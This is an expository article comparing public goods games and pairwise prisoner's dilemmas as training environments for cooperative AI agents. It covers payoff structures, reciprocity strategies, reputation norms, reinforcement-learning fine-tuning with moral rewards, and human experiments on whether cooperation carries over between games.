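# Public goods games and pairwise dilemmas as training environments for cooperative AI agents

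## What are the two kinds of game, and what counts as learning to cooperate?

Researchers can use group games or two-player games to teach AI agents to cooperate, and it is an open question whether the choice affects what the agents learn. *Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 paper, reports that a language model took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated tasks after training on a repeated public goods game, which is played in groups. The paper reports no such reduction after training on two-player reciprocity games.

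Both kinds of game are social dilemmas, in which each player gains by not cooperating, but all are worse off if nobody cooperates. Pfattheicher and Keller (2014), in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, give the example of picnics in a public park. Taking rubbish home is a nuisance, so each visitor does better by leaving it behind, but if everyone does, the park is spoiled. Economists and biologists represent such situations with a few numbers, called payoffs, to work out what a purely self-interested player would do and compare it with what people or programs do.

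### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) defines the game by four payoffs. If both cooperate, each gets R (the reward); if both defect, each gets P (the punishment). If only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). Defecting must give a higher payoff whatever the partner does (T > R and P > S), and mutual cooperation must give each player more than mutual defection (R > P), so T > R > P > S.

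Robert Axelrod, a political scientist who ran computer tournaments of the game in the 1980s, used T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. If the partner cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives the player more in either case, but if both players defect, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would have got by cooperating.

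In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same pair plays many rounds, so a player can answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. If another round is likely enough and both players reciprocate, cooperating can become the self-interested choice. Researchers usually add the condition 2R > T + S, so that two players earn more by cooperating steadily than by taking turns exploiting each other. Over two rounds with Axelrod's payoffs, steady cooperation earns each player 6 and taking turns earns 5.

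The standard reciprocal strategy is tit-for-tat. As Axelrod describes it on his *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site*, the program cooperates on the first move and then does whatever the other player did on the move before. Suppose a partner plays this way for ten rounds. Cooperating throughout earns 30 points, while defecting throughout earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, 14 in all. (Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth would earn 32. Axelrod closed off this trick in his second tournament by not telling entrants how long the matches would last.)

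Tit-for-tat won both of Axelrod's tournaments, the first with 14 entries and the second with 63. Axelrod attributed its success to five properties: it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives, it does not try to outscore its partner, and it is simple. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original programs and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat came first in about 63% of the runs, and a more complex variant won most of the rest. They found that the original field was especially favourable to tit-for-tat, so its victories depended partly on which programs people submitted. Tit-for-tat remains the usual reference point for direct reciprocity and a common training partner. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, chose it as an opponent for a language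 model because it forgives, defends itself and is easy to interpret, which they thought might make it a good teacher.

### The public goods game

Each member of a group receives an endowment of tokens and decides how many to pay into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and shares it equally among all members, including any who paid nothing. For player i in a group of N,

payoff of i = e − c_i + m × (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_N)

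where e is the endowment, c_i is the player's own contribution, and m is the marginal return, the multiplier divided by the group size. A token paid in costs its owner 1 and brings back m. If m is below 1, a self-interested player gives nothing, whatever the others do. The same token brings the group as a whole N × m, which is just the multiplier, so if the multiplier is above 1 the group does best when everyone gives everything. Both conditions have to hold for the game to be a dilemma. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, who had language models play the game, state them together: the multiplier must lie between 1 and the group size.

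Pfattheicher and Keller ran the game with groups of four, an endowment of 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, so the marginal return was 0.4. If all four players give everything, the pool of 80 grows to 128 and each takes 32. If one player keeps his tokens while the other three give theirs, he ends with 44 and they each end with 24. If nobody gives, everyone stays at 20. The table shows one player's payoff when the others give everything or nothing.

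| | No other gives | One other gives | Two others give | Three others give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player gives 20 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
| Player gives 0 | 20 | 28 | 36 | 44 |

In every column, a player earns 12 more by keeping all their tokens than by giving them all. Players can also give only some of their tokens. Each token withheld earns its owner 0.6 more and lowers the other three players' payoffs by 0.4 each, or 1.2 in total.

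A designer can make a group larger while holding either the marginal return or the multiplier fixed. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* held the marginal return at 0.3 for groups of 10 and of 100. Giving a token cost the giver 0.7 in either case, but the token was worth 3 to the small group and 30 to the large one. If the multiplier is fixed instead, giving becomes more expensive as the group grows: a multiplier of 1.6 means a marginal return of 0.4 for four players and about 0.23 for seven. The theoretical model in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* predicts that cooperation rises with group size in a public goods game with a constant marginal return, and falls with group size in a many-player prisoner's dilemma with a given cost and benefit. One can therefore reasonably predict that larger groups will cooperate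 more or less, depending on what else the designer changes.

### Where the two games overlap

*Action Being Character* states that a public goods game with two players who either contribute or free-ride is a prisoner's dilemma. For example, if each player has an endowment of 10 and must give all or nothing, a multiplier of 1.5 makes the marginal return 0.75. If both give, each gets 15. If neither gives, each keeps 10. If only one gives, the pool pays 7.5 to each player, so the giver ends with 7.5 and the other with 17.5. These payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma because 17.5 > 15 > 10 > 7.5 matches the order T > R > P > S, and twice 15 exceeds 17.5 + 7.5.

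Tennant and colleagues trained their model on a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Multiplying each payoff by 2.5 and adding 7.5 gives 17.5, 15, 10 and 7.5, the payoffs of the two-player public goods game just described. This rescaling leaves every strategic comparison unchanged, so the two games are strategically the same. Axelrod's payoffs can't be converted this way, because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, whereas in the standard public goods game the gain from keeping one's tokens is the same whatever the others do. So every two-player, all-or-nothing public goods game that meets the dilemma conditions is a prisoner's dilemma, but some prisoner's dilemmas are not public goods games.

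If the two games can coincide, each name is best read as a label for a set of features that usually occur together. The prisoner's dilemma normally has two players and two actions, and a player who responds to a defection harms only the person who defected. The public goods game normally has more players and graded contributions, and a player can respond to a free-rider only by giving less, which harms everyone else in the group. In the four-player example, a player who withholds 20 tokens to punish a free-rider lowers the free-rider's payoff by 8 tokens, and also lowers the payoffs of the two members who gave in full by 8 each.

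Experimenters have taken these bundles apart in various ways:

- In *Right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex regulates default prosociality preference*, pairs of participants played a prisoner's dilemma with graded actions. Each had 1,000 yen and chose, in steps of 100, how much to pass to the other, and the experimenters doubled whatever they passed.
- The public goods game in *Ripples in the pond* has four players and no middle course: each gives all 50 tokens to the group or keeps them all.
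- *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* analyses a repeated group game with two actions, in which each player can condition the next move on the preceding rounds. Its authors chose endless repetition in order to make direct reciprocity possible in a group.
- Pfattheicher and Keller let players pay to cut the payoff of a particular member, at three units removed for each unit spent. They also reshuffled the groups after every round so that nobody met the same person twice, which ruled direct reciprocity out.
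- Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let their language models join an institution whose members could pay either to reward or to punish one another individually.

If training on one game carries over to other tasks and training on the other does not, the difference could be due to the number of players, the graded choice or the lack of a way to single out a partner. An experimenter would have to change these one at a time to find out.

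### How an agent learns from a game

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions with higher rewards become more likely. The agent may start as a small program that acts at random, or as a language model already trained on a large amount of text, in which case this further training is called fine-tuning.

Tennant and colleagues, for example, trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from Google. The model received a written prompt with the payoff table and both players' previous moves, and answered with the label of an action. A program calculated the reward, and the algorithm updated the model after each batch of games. They repeated this cycle 1,000 times. One penalty applied when the model answered with anything other than the two permitted labels. Another discouraged it from drifting too far from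 its original state, since a model that drifts can lose abilities such as writing coherent text.

The designer chooses the source of the reward separately from the game. Companies commonly have human raters compare possible answers, train a reward model to predict the raters' preferences, and use its scores to fine-tune a language model. Tennant and colleagues object that this is expensive, that the raters may be unrepresentative, and that nobody writes down the values the model learns. They propose a moral reward instead, where the designer states an ethical rule and computes the score from it. The score could be the total payoff of both players, for example, or a penalty for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated.

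They acknowledge that someone must specify an explicit rule for each environment, whereas human raters can judge text about anything. A total-payoff rule also requires an agent to observe everyone's payoffs, while the fine requires it only to remember its partner's last move.

Rewarding an agent for the group's total payoff also removes the dilemma for that agent. In the four-player example, giving a token lowers the giver's payoff by 0.6 but raises the group's total by 0.6, so an agent scored on the total has no reason to keep any tokens. It can earn a perfect score without ever weighing its own interest against the group's. High cooperation during training is therefore expected, and is weak evidence of how the agent will behave elsewhere.

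### Policies, dispositions and distances of transfer

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation the agent can observe. Tit-for-tat is a policy, and so is "always defect". A cooperative disposition is a tendency to cooperate that holds across games, partners and wordings.

Three agents could each play a hundred rounds with a tit-for-tat partner and cooperate in every round for different reasons. The first copies its partner's last move, the second cooperates with anyone, and the third picks whichever action the prompt lists first. Because their records are identical, we can tell them apart only by changing the situation. The first would start defecting against a partner who defects, while the second would keep cooperating. The third would defect if the prompt listed defection first.

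Researchers who study people face the same problem, and some address it by measuring each person's choices in more than one situation. Haas, Wittelsberger and colleagues (2021), in *Utilizing Incentivized Economic Experiments to Test for Social Skills Acquisition*, ask children what they would do in a prisoner's dilemma if their partner cooperated and if their partner defected. They use the two answers to sort the children into those who always cooperate, those who never do, and conditional cooperators. In *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, the experimenters first assessed each participant's disposition in one version of the public goods game, then observed the same person in another version with new group members.

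For trained agents, the corresponding evidence is transfer, which occurs when training in one environment changes an agent's behaviour in another where it did not train. How much transfer proves depends on how far apart the two environments are, and four distances are worth distinguishing.

The smallest change is to keep the same game but use new payoffs or labels. Tennant and colleagues called the two actions "action1" and "action2" in training and "action3" and "action4" in their main tests. When they also swapped the meanings of the two training labels, the model's behaviour changed, so part of what it had learned depended on the labels themselves.

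A second distance from training is the same game with new co-players. An agent that learned against tit-for-tat may meet one that moves at random or always defects. This is partly a test of whether the agent can be exploited, since one that continues to cooperate with everyone has kept its tendency to cooperate but left itself open to defectors.

A bigger change from training is a different game, with a different structure of incentives. Tennant and colleagues tested their prisoner's dilemma models on four other two-player games, all in the same tabular format. *MoralReason* (2025) raises the obvious objection that it is hard to prove a model has generalised when the training and test scenarios are so alike. Moving from a prisoner's dilemma to a public goods game is also a change of game, though the arithmetic above shows that the two can be identical when the group has two members.

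The tasks furthest from the training game are not games, and have no payoff table or action called "cooperate". The harmful-action result in *Pedagogical Games* is a claim about this kind of task. Tennant and colleagues also tested their models on three unrelated prompts without payoffs, but those prompts kept the action labels from training, so the test is much closer to training than it appears.

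The order is only rough, since an agent may cope with a new game and still fail when the labels are swapped. At any distance, a change in behavior counts only if it comes from the training. Haas and colleagues test transfer in the opposite direction, from physical education lessons on teamwork and fairness to play in economic games. At each of four schools, they gave the special lessons to one class and ordinary lessons to another. Without the second class, a change in the children's play could have come from growing older or from having played the games before. For a language model, the equivalent is to compare the trained model with the same model before fine-tuning, and with a copy trained for the same amount on the same game but for a reward with no moral content.

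## What does each game require a player to work out?

A player in an iterated prisoner's dilemma must remember and predict the behavior of one partner, while a player in a public goods game must do this for several others. The group member also can't respond to any of them separately, because each contribution affects the whole group. This makes reciprocity harder to sustain in a group than in a pair.

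### Following one partner

Pfeiffer, Rutte and colleagues state the basic demand of direct reciprocity: players must recognise their present partner and remember how their last encounter with that partner went. Tit-for-tat needs no more than this. (Pfeiffer and colleagues also found a way around it. In small groups whose members meet in changing pairs, cooperation can arise among players who respond to their last encounter, whoever it was with.)

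Remembering one move is no longer enough once players make mistakes. Suppose Alice and Bob both play tit-for-tat and have been cooperating, and Alice defects by accident. In the next round, Bob copies her defection while Alice copies his cooperation. They then swap roles every round, each punishing the other for the previous punishment. With Axelrod's payoffs, each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3 until another accident breaks the pattern.

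To avoid this, a player has to judge whether a defection was an attack, a slip, or a fair response to something the player did earlier. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Yohsuke Murase and Seung Ki Baek, 2020) describes a two-player strategy for making this judgement. The player cooperates if both players did so last time, accepts punishment for their own mistake, punishes the partner's defection, takes any chance to restore cooperation, and defects in all other cases. Under these rules, Alice cooperates in the round after her accident and lets Bob defect once, and then both go back to cooperating. The player needs to remember the last three rounds to use this strategy.

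People also seem to look ahead. *Neural implementation of computational mechanisms underlying the continuous trade-off* compared eighteen models of how people behave towards a co-player in a game with graded moves. In the simplest models, players copied the co-player's last move or last change of move. People were better described by a model in which players predict the co-player's next move and reciprocate that predicted move.

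### Predicting a group

A selfish player of the standard public goods game doesn't need to predict what the others will do, because keeping a token always earns more than giving it. A player does need to predict this if they want to give about as much as the others, or hope that giving now will keep the others giving later. They then have to choose an amount, weighing their own loss against a gain spread over everyone. In a group of ten with a multiplier of 1.6, giving 20 tokens costs the giver 16.8 and brings the other nine 3.2 each, while in the group of four it costs the giver 12 and brings the others 8 each.

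Park, Sestito and colleagues (2019), in *Neural computations underlying strategic social decision-making in groups*, studied how people make this calculation. Participants played 12 games of 15 rounds each in groups of five, not knowing that a computer program made the other four members' decisions. In each round, every member received one unit and either gave it or kept it. If enough members gave (two in some games, four in others), all five received two units. The threshold gives even a selfish player a reason to predict the others' choices correctly, because a contribution is wasted if too few others give or if enough already do.

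The researchers fitted four models to the participants' choices. In the best one, a player updates an estimate of how likely the others are to free-ride after each round. The player then combines the immediate reward from giving with the rewards to expect from the group over the remaining rounds. The fitted weights averaged 0.65 for the immediate reward and 0.35 for the future ones. Models that used only one of the two fitted worse, as did a model in which players react to unequal contributions.

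Park and colleagues also tried having the players in their model consider what the others believe, but this didn't improve the fit. They suggest this may be partly because participants saw how many members had contributed but not which ones. University of Washington's *Researchers get glimpse into a human mind as it makes choices* (2019) describes a similar finding from another experiment on group decisions. Modelling each person's mind works well with one partner but is much harder in a large group, where people seem to model a single average mind for everyone instead.

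### How much patience cooperation needs

To compare the two games exactly, suppose every member of a group of n contributes until someone defects, then never contributes again. Each contribution is 1, the multiplier is r, and δ is the probability that another round follows the current one.

If everyone keeps contributing, each member earns r − 1 per round on top of the endowment. A member who defects while the other n − 1 contribute earns r(n − 1)/n in that round. After that, contributions stop and the extra earnings are zero. Steady contribution earns r − 1 now, δ(r − 1) in expectation from the next round, δ²(r − 1) from the one after, and so on, which adds up to (r − 1)/(1 − δ). So contributing pays if

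(r − 1)/(1 − δ) ≥ r(n − 1)/n

and solving this for δ gives

δ ≥ (n − r)/(r(n − 1))

The table applies the formula to a multiplier of 1.6 and an endowment of 20 tokens, which players either give or keep in full.

| | Group of 2 | Group of 4 | Group of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal return | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Gain from defecting once | 4 | 12 | 16.8 |
| Loss in each later round | 12 | 12 | 12 |
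| Smallest δ at which contributing pays | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The loss from a breakdown is the same in every column, with each member going from 32 tokens a round to 20. The temptation to defect grows with group size, because a defector gives up most of the return on their own tokens in a pair but very little of it in a group of ten. Players in a group of four need to expect one more round on average for contributing to be worthwhile, compared with 1.4 in a group of ten.

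However, the threshold levels off as the group grows, and with a multiplier of 1.6 it never exceeds 0.625. If the designer instead holds the marginal return at 0.4, the threshold falls from 0.5 for four players to 0.17 for ten, because a breakdown in cooperation destroys a much larger joint gain in the larger group. The patience required therefore can't by itself explain why reciprocity is difficult in large groups.

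The assumptions behind the formula are a more likely explanation. The formula assumes that every member sees every contribution, never makes a mistake, doesn't know which round is the last, and trusts the others to follow the same strategy. Mistakes are especially damaging because a single one ends cooperation for good. If each player accidentally defects in 2% of rounds, the first accident comes after about 25 rounds on average in a pair, 13 in a group of four, and five or six in a group of ten.

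People in real groups also make memory errors. *Reciprocity*, a review of the behavioural research, cites laboratory work in which people made errors over 20% of the time when tracking ten partners over several rounds. It compares this with theoretical models in which a 2% error rate makes reciprocity unlikely to evolve in groups of four.

### Why reciprocity weakens in a group

A more forgiving strategy could survive accidents, as Murase and Baek's does in a pair. But withholding a contribution in a group hurts everyone, and the other members may not understand why it happened. Suppose Charlie joins Alice and Bob, and sees Bob withhold. Bob may be punishing Alice for an earlier defection, or he may be free-riding. In *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, Murase and Baek say this ambiguity is why an earlier solution for pairs fails with three players. The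 ambiguity hardly arises in a pair, because Bob could only be punishing Alice, and she can check her own record.

In one solution for groups, each player counts how often every member has defected since the last round in which all of them contributed. The members with the most defections contribute, which amounts to accepting punishment, while the others withhold until the counts are equal. Then everyone contributes again. If Alice defects by mistake, Bob and Charlie withhold in the next round while she contributes, and all three contribute in the round after that.

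If everyone uses Murase and Baek's strategy, no member can gain by abandoning it, whatever the size of the group, as long as errors are rare and the game continues indefinitely. Any strategy with these properties has to look back at least n rounds in a group of n players. Theirs looks back 2n − 1, which is seven rounds for a group of four and nineteen for a group of ten. Larger groups also recover less easily from mutual defection. One accidental act of cooperation is enough for a pair to recover, but a group of four needs three such accidents in the same round. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *Small games and long memories promote cooperation*, also found that group size and memory affect cooperation in repeated public goods games.

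It isn't clear that people keep records this long. *Three is a crowd in iterated prisoner's dilemmas* reports experiments with groups of two to five in which players' choices depended on the previous round, with no significant effect of earlier rounds.

A larger group also makes it harder for one member to influence the others. The natural group version of tit-for-tat, called proportional tit-for-tat, cooperates with a probability equal to the share of the others who cooperated in the last round. One defector among three co-players lowers that probability from 1 to 2/3. Among nine co-players it falls only to 8/9, so the defector sees little response. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014) proved in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas* that this strategy guarantees its user the average payoff of the other members over the long run, in a group of any size. The strategy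 therefore protects its user from exploitation on average, but a free-rider can still earn more than the members who contribute.

They also measured how much control one player has over the others' payoffs. In an iterated prisoner's dilemma, a player can choose a strategy that fixes the partner's average payoff, whatever the partner does. In a public goods game, a single player can fix the average payoff of the others only if the group has no more than 2r/(r − 1) members, where r is the multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.6, this means at most five. In *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game*, Pan, Hao and colleagues (2015) likewise found that such control requires few players or a small multiplier. In larger groups, players can regain this control if enough of them form an alliance and follow the same strategy.

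These limits affect which strategies survive. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued in *The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups* (1988) that reciprocity is unlikely to evolve in large groups. The models of that period used threshold versions of tit-for-tat, which cooperate if at least a certain number of the others did so in the last round. The threshold is hard to set. A player who insists that everyone else cooperate stops contributing after one defector or one accident, but a player who tolerates some defectors lets them free-ride safely.

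In *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015) reached a similar conclusion with a wider range of strategies. They simulated a population of 100 players who formed random groups, played a repeated public goods game with a multiplier of 2, and tended to copy whoever earned more. Generous strategies, which cooperate after everyone has cooperated and sometimes forgive defection, were the most common in groups of fewer than six. In larger groups, unconditional defectors took over, along with players whose strategies ensured they earned more than the others.

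In another simulation from the same 2015 paper, one player kept a fixed strategy while the rest adapted. In small groups, a reciprocal player drew the others towards cooperation. Once groups reached eight players, the fixed player's strategy made little difference to how the others behaved, except that an unconditional cooperator attracted defectors. Part of this decline may come from the payoffs, since a multiplier of 2 gives a marginal return of 0.5 in a group of four and 0.25 in a group of eight. Hilbe and colleagues note that at least one cooperative strategy still does well in large groups if the multiplier rises with group size.

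### Graded actions

Most of these models allow only two actions. The continuous prisoner's dilemma is the usual way to add graded actions to a two-player game. In *Effects of neighbourhood size and connectivity on spatial Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma*, each player chooses an investment I of any size, which lowers their own payoff by C(I) and raises their partner's by B(I). If players 1 and 2 invest I₁ and I₂, player 1 earns B(I₂) − C(I₁). Restricting the players to two levels of investment gives the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. If players meet at random and nothing else connects them, investments evolve towards zero from any starting level, because a player who invests less than the others always does better.

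When the same players meet repeatedly, graded actions let them respond in proportion to what others do, but also make it harder to tell cooperation from defection. A player who gives 18 of 20 tokens might be testing the others or just being careful. If everyone starts by giving 20 tokens and then gives 90% of the previous round's average, contributions fall below 8 by the tenth round without anyone obviously trying to exploit the others.

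Takezawa and Price (2010), in *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"*, asked whether the pessimism about large groups came from assuming that players had only two actions. In their model of a repeated group dilemma, players could vary how much they cooperated. Graded reciprocity had a much wider basin of attraction than all-or-nothing reciprocity, so a population could start with far fewer reciprocators and still end up cooperating. The advantage grew with the marginal return. A plausible reason is that a graded reciprocator can respond to one free-rider by cooperating slightly less, instead of having to choose between full cooperation and none.

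Takezawa and Price's result is weaker on how cooperation could begin, because a few graded reciprocators could realistically spread through a population of defectors only when the marginal return was close to its maximum. They therefore concluded that graded reciprocity evolves more easily than two-action reciprocity in large groups only in unusual circumstances.

### Punishing one member

Players who can reduce a particular person's payoff no longer have to punish the whole group. In the four-player game, under Pfattheicher and Keller's rule that one unit spent removes three, the other members can cancel a free-rider's gain of 12 tokens by spending four between them, and nobody else loses anything. To take away the same 12 tokens by withholding contributions, they would have to hold back 30 tokens in total, and each cut would also hurt the other contributors.

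Pairwise incentives make a free-rider accountable to each of the other members separately, as a defector in a prisoner's dilemma is to a partner. Hilbe and colleagues (2015) list these incentives as one of three ways large groups might sustain cooperation, along with alliances and central institutions.

Targeted punishment creates another dilemma, though. Players who punish by withholding a contribution save tokens at that moment, while those who pay to punish lose them. Everyone in the group benefits if the free-rider reforms, so a selfish member would leave the punishing to someone else. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, observe that people punish even when they will never meet the offender again, and treat this as a puzzle for evolutionary theory. There is also little evidence on how well punishment works as groups grow. According to *Cooperation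 in Groups of Different Sizes*, experiments on punishment and reputation have mostly used small groups.

### Reputation in groups of three

Reputation is another way to single out a free-rider. In indirect reciprocity, players cooperate with people who have a good reputation, including strangers, and their own reputation depends on how they act. Researchers usually model this with pairs. A donor decides whether to give up some of its payoff to help a recipient, and an observer then labels the donor good or bad under a norm that the whole population shares. Under the simplest norm, image scoring, the observer labels a donor good for helping and bad for refusing. Its weakness is that a donor gets a bad label even for refusing to help a known defector.

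Earlier theorists identified eight norms, known as the leading eight, that avoid this problem and reliably support cooperation between pairs. Under all eight, a donor who helps a good recipient is labelled good, a donor who refuses to help a good recipient is labelled bad, and a good donor who refuses to help a bad recipient stays good.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, extended the theory to public goods games with three or more players. In the three-player version, a strategy specifies whether a player contributes, given their own label and the number of good co-players (two, one or none). A norm assigns a label to each action in each of these six situations. The team checked all 262,144 combinations of a norm and a strategy to see which were cooperative and stable. A combination is stable if a few players with any different strategy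 would earn less than the rest.

Wei and colleagues found 656 such combinations with a multiplier of 2 and error rates of 2%. The number fell to 250 at a multiplier of 1.5 and to 128 at 1.1. Those 128 also yielded more than 90% of the highest possible payoff. Wei and colleagues summarise what they share as "all good, help; one bad, halt". Players should contribute if both co-players are good, and a good player should withhold if exactly one of them is bad. The 128 norms differ in what they prescribe in the remaining situations, such as a group with two bad co-players.

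The first half of the rule carries over directly from the leading eight, but the second half is less obvious. The leading eight permit a good donor to refuse a bad recipient. In the group version, a good player needs to withhold even when only one co-player is bad. Wei and colleagues explain that withholding only when all the co-players are bad would come too late. When free-riders are rare, a free-rider almost always meets two cooperators, so the group has exactly one bad member. If the good players still contribute, the free-rider profits and free-riding spreads. Groups with two free-riders hardly ever form, so the norm's rule for them matters little.

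Withholding cannot target a single co-player. In a group with one good and one bad co-player, it hurts both equally, but it still counts as justified under the norm. Because labels are public and everyone shares the norm, observers can tell justified withholding from free-riding without a long record of past rounds. Public labels and a shared norm are both strong assumptions.

In the pairwise theory, a population with a given norm and strategy always settles at the same level of good reputation, wherever it starts, but 12 of the 128 three-player combinations can settle at either of two levels. If too few members are good at the start, nearly everyone ends up with a bad label and keeps it, because a bad player rarely finds the good co-players needed to earn a good one. This happened when observers wrongly assigned bad labels much more often than good ones.

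Wei and colleagues call the rule "necessary and sufficient" for cooperation to emerge in their abstract, but in their discussion they say it is not sufficient, because of these tipping points. "Necessary" also needs qualifying, since 528 of the combinations that were stable at a multiplier of 2 fall outside the 128. The rule is better described as necessary for cooperation when the multiplier is low.

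Reputation within a small group can also work against cooperation in a larger one. *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation* (Schnell and Muthukrishna, 2024) models people who can cooperate either with only their own group or more widely. In the model, the smaller group's reputation system undermines the larger one's under a range of realistic conditions. A reply, *Indirect reciprocity can foster large-scale cooperation* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2024), questions the model's assumption that people exchange help based on reputation only with members of their own group.

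Wei and colleagues then gave the three-player cases to OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in late 2025. They described each player's label and action in neutral terms and asked 50 times per case whether the action was acceptable. When given only the basic facts, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding in almost every situation, a pattern close to image scoring.

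Two longer prompts made the models more likely to approve of withholding, mainly when both co-players were bad. One prompt summarised the leading eight, and the other explained that the aim was to sustain cooperation and deter free-riding. When exactly one co-player was bad, the models approved of withholding only in a minority of cases. The pattern was similar when the prompts used the words "cooperate" and "defect".

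Wei and colleagues conclude that the models are too forgiving and that free-riders could exploit cooperation based on the models' judgements. That conclusion follows within the theory, but the models' answers are not obviously mistakes. One prompt summarised the leading eight only for pairs, and the models extended the summary to groups in the way that Wei and colleagues themselves call intuitive. The other prompt asked the models to preserve fair treatment across participants, and withholding cooperation from a group with one good co-player harms someone who has done nothing wrong.

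## Do people carry cooperation from one game to the other?

People who cooperate in one social dilemma are somewhat more likely to cooperate in another. People also give more in a group game if they have just played pairwise games that rewarded cooperation rather than defection. Only the second finding is evidence of transfer, because the first could reflect a lasting disposition to cooperate rather than anything learned from either game.

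### Do the same people cooperate in both games?

In 2014, Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand proposed that people have a "cooperative phenotype", a general tendency to give something up to benefit others that appears in many games. *Extending the cooperative phenotype* (2017) tested this in more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States, and found that cooperation was positively correlated across economic games in all four countries. Cooperative people were also more likely to trust strangers and to judge moral dilemmas by rules about which acts are right or wrong.

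Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) give some idea of how strong the correlations are in *Habits of Virtue*, where 96 people played several one-shot games. Contributions to a public goods game correlated at 0.50 with gifts in a dictator game, where one player divides money with another who has no say. They correlated at 0.46 with repayments in a trust game, where one player can send money that the experimenter triples, and the other decides how much to send back. A correlation of 0.5 means that one choice accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. These correlations may be a little high, because the participants had just come from two treatments, one designed to make people more cooperative and the other less.

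None of those one-shot games was a prisoner's dilemma. Rostovtseva, Weissing and colleagues (2020), in *Sex differences in cooperativeness*, ran both games with the same people, Buryat students from southern Siberia. They analysed data from 194 participants, half men and half women. Everyone first played three rounds of a public goods game in a same-sex group of four, with 20 tokens a round and a multiplier of 2. Each then played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each of four new partners. The players sat facing each other but were not allowed to communicate.

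The researchers sorted the players into types by their contributions in the public goods game. The most cooperative type, 36% of the men and 21% of the women, gave at least 15 of their 20 tokens in every round. Among the women, this type also cooperated most often in the prisoner's dilemmas, and significantly more often than women who gave little throughout, started low or occasionally gave nothing. Among the men, cooperation in the dilemmas did not differ significantly between types. According to the abstract, both men and women who cooperated more in one game also cooperated more in the other, but the analysis supports this only for women.

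The men were nevertheless more consistent within each game. Half of them made the same choice with all four partners in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 29% of the women, and the men's contributions to the group varied less from round to round. How consistently a person plays one game can therefore be a poor guide to how they will play another.

The link among the women may not come from a lasting disposition either. Everyone played the group game first, and the women's behaviour in it depended more on the group they were in than the men's did. A woman whose group had cooperated might then have expected more cooperation from her next four partners. Rostovtseva and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed order makes such carry-over unavoidable.

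In *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) tested whether inequality aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs, could explain the same person's choices in four games: an ultimatum game (one player proposes a split of money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses), a dictator game, a public goods game, and a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. They measured each participant's inequality aversion with two numbers. Their model predicted the sample's overall behaviour better than it predicted individuals' behaviour. It seemed to capture different motives in different games, and those motives were only weakly correlated within a person.

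A model can accurately predict how many people in a group will cooperate without predicting which ones will. Suppose 40 of 100 people cooperate in each of two games. A model that predicts a 40% cooperation rate in each game is right about the sample. But if people's choices in the two games are unrelated, only about 16 will cooperate in both, and the model will be little help in identifying them.

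Blanco and colleagues' result is compatible with a cooperative phenotype, because people's choices can be correlated across games even if inequality aversion does not explain the correlation. But it is evidence against treating a contribution in a group and a cooperative move in a pair as measurements of the same underlying quantity.

### Conditional cooperators and free-riders

Many people may have no fixed level of cooperation to carry from game to game, because what they give depends on what they expect from others. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) asked participants in a one-shot public goods game how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. Half were conditional cooperators, and a third were free-riders.

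Hiraishi, Shikishima and colleagues (2015), in *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games*, used the same method with twins in Japan, who played the four-player game described earlier. The 296 participants gave an average of 7.25 of their 20 tokens when they didn't know what the others were giving. They gave 2.4 if the others averaged 1 token, 6.7 if the others averaged 10, and 9.7 if the others gave everything. About 16% gave the same amount whatever the others did.

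On average, participants gave about 0.4 tokens more for each extra token the others gave. If four people behaved like this average participant and responded each round to the round before, their contributions would start at 7.25, fall to about 5.2 and then 4.4, and settle just below 4. Cooperation would decline even though nobody's disposition had changed. An observer who compared the first round of this game with the last round of another might wrongly conclude that the players were inconsistent.

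Conditional cooperation also differs from the behaviour a designer would get by rewarding agents for the group's total payoff. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out that a player who maximises social welfare, or who enjoys giving, should contribute the same amount whatever the others do. Many people instead adjust their contributions to what others give, which is closer to tit-for-tat than to maximising collective welfare.

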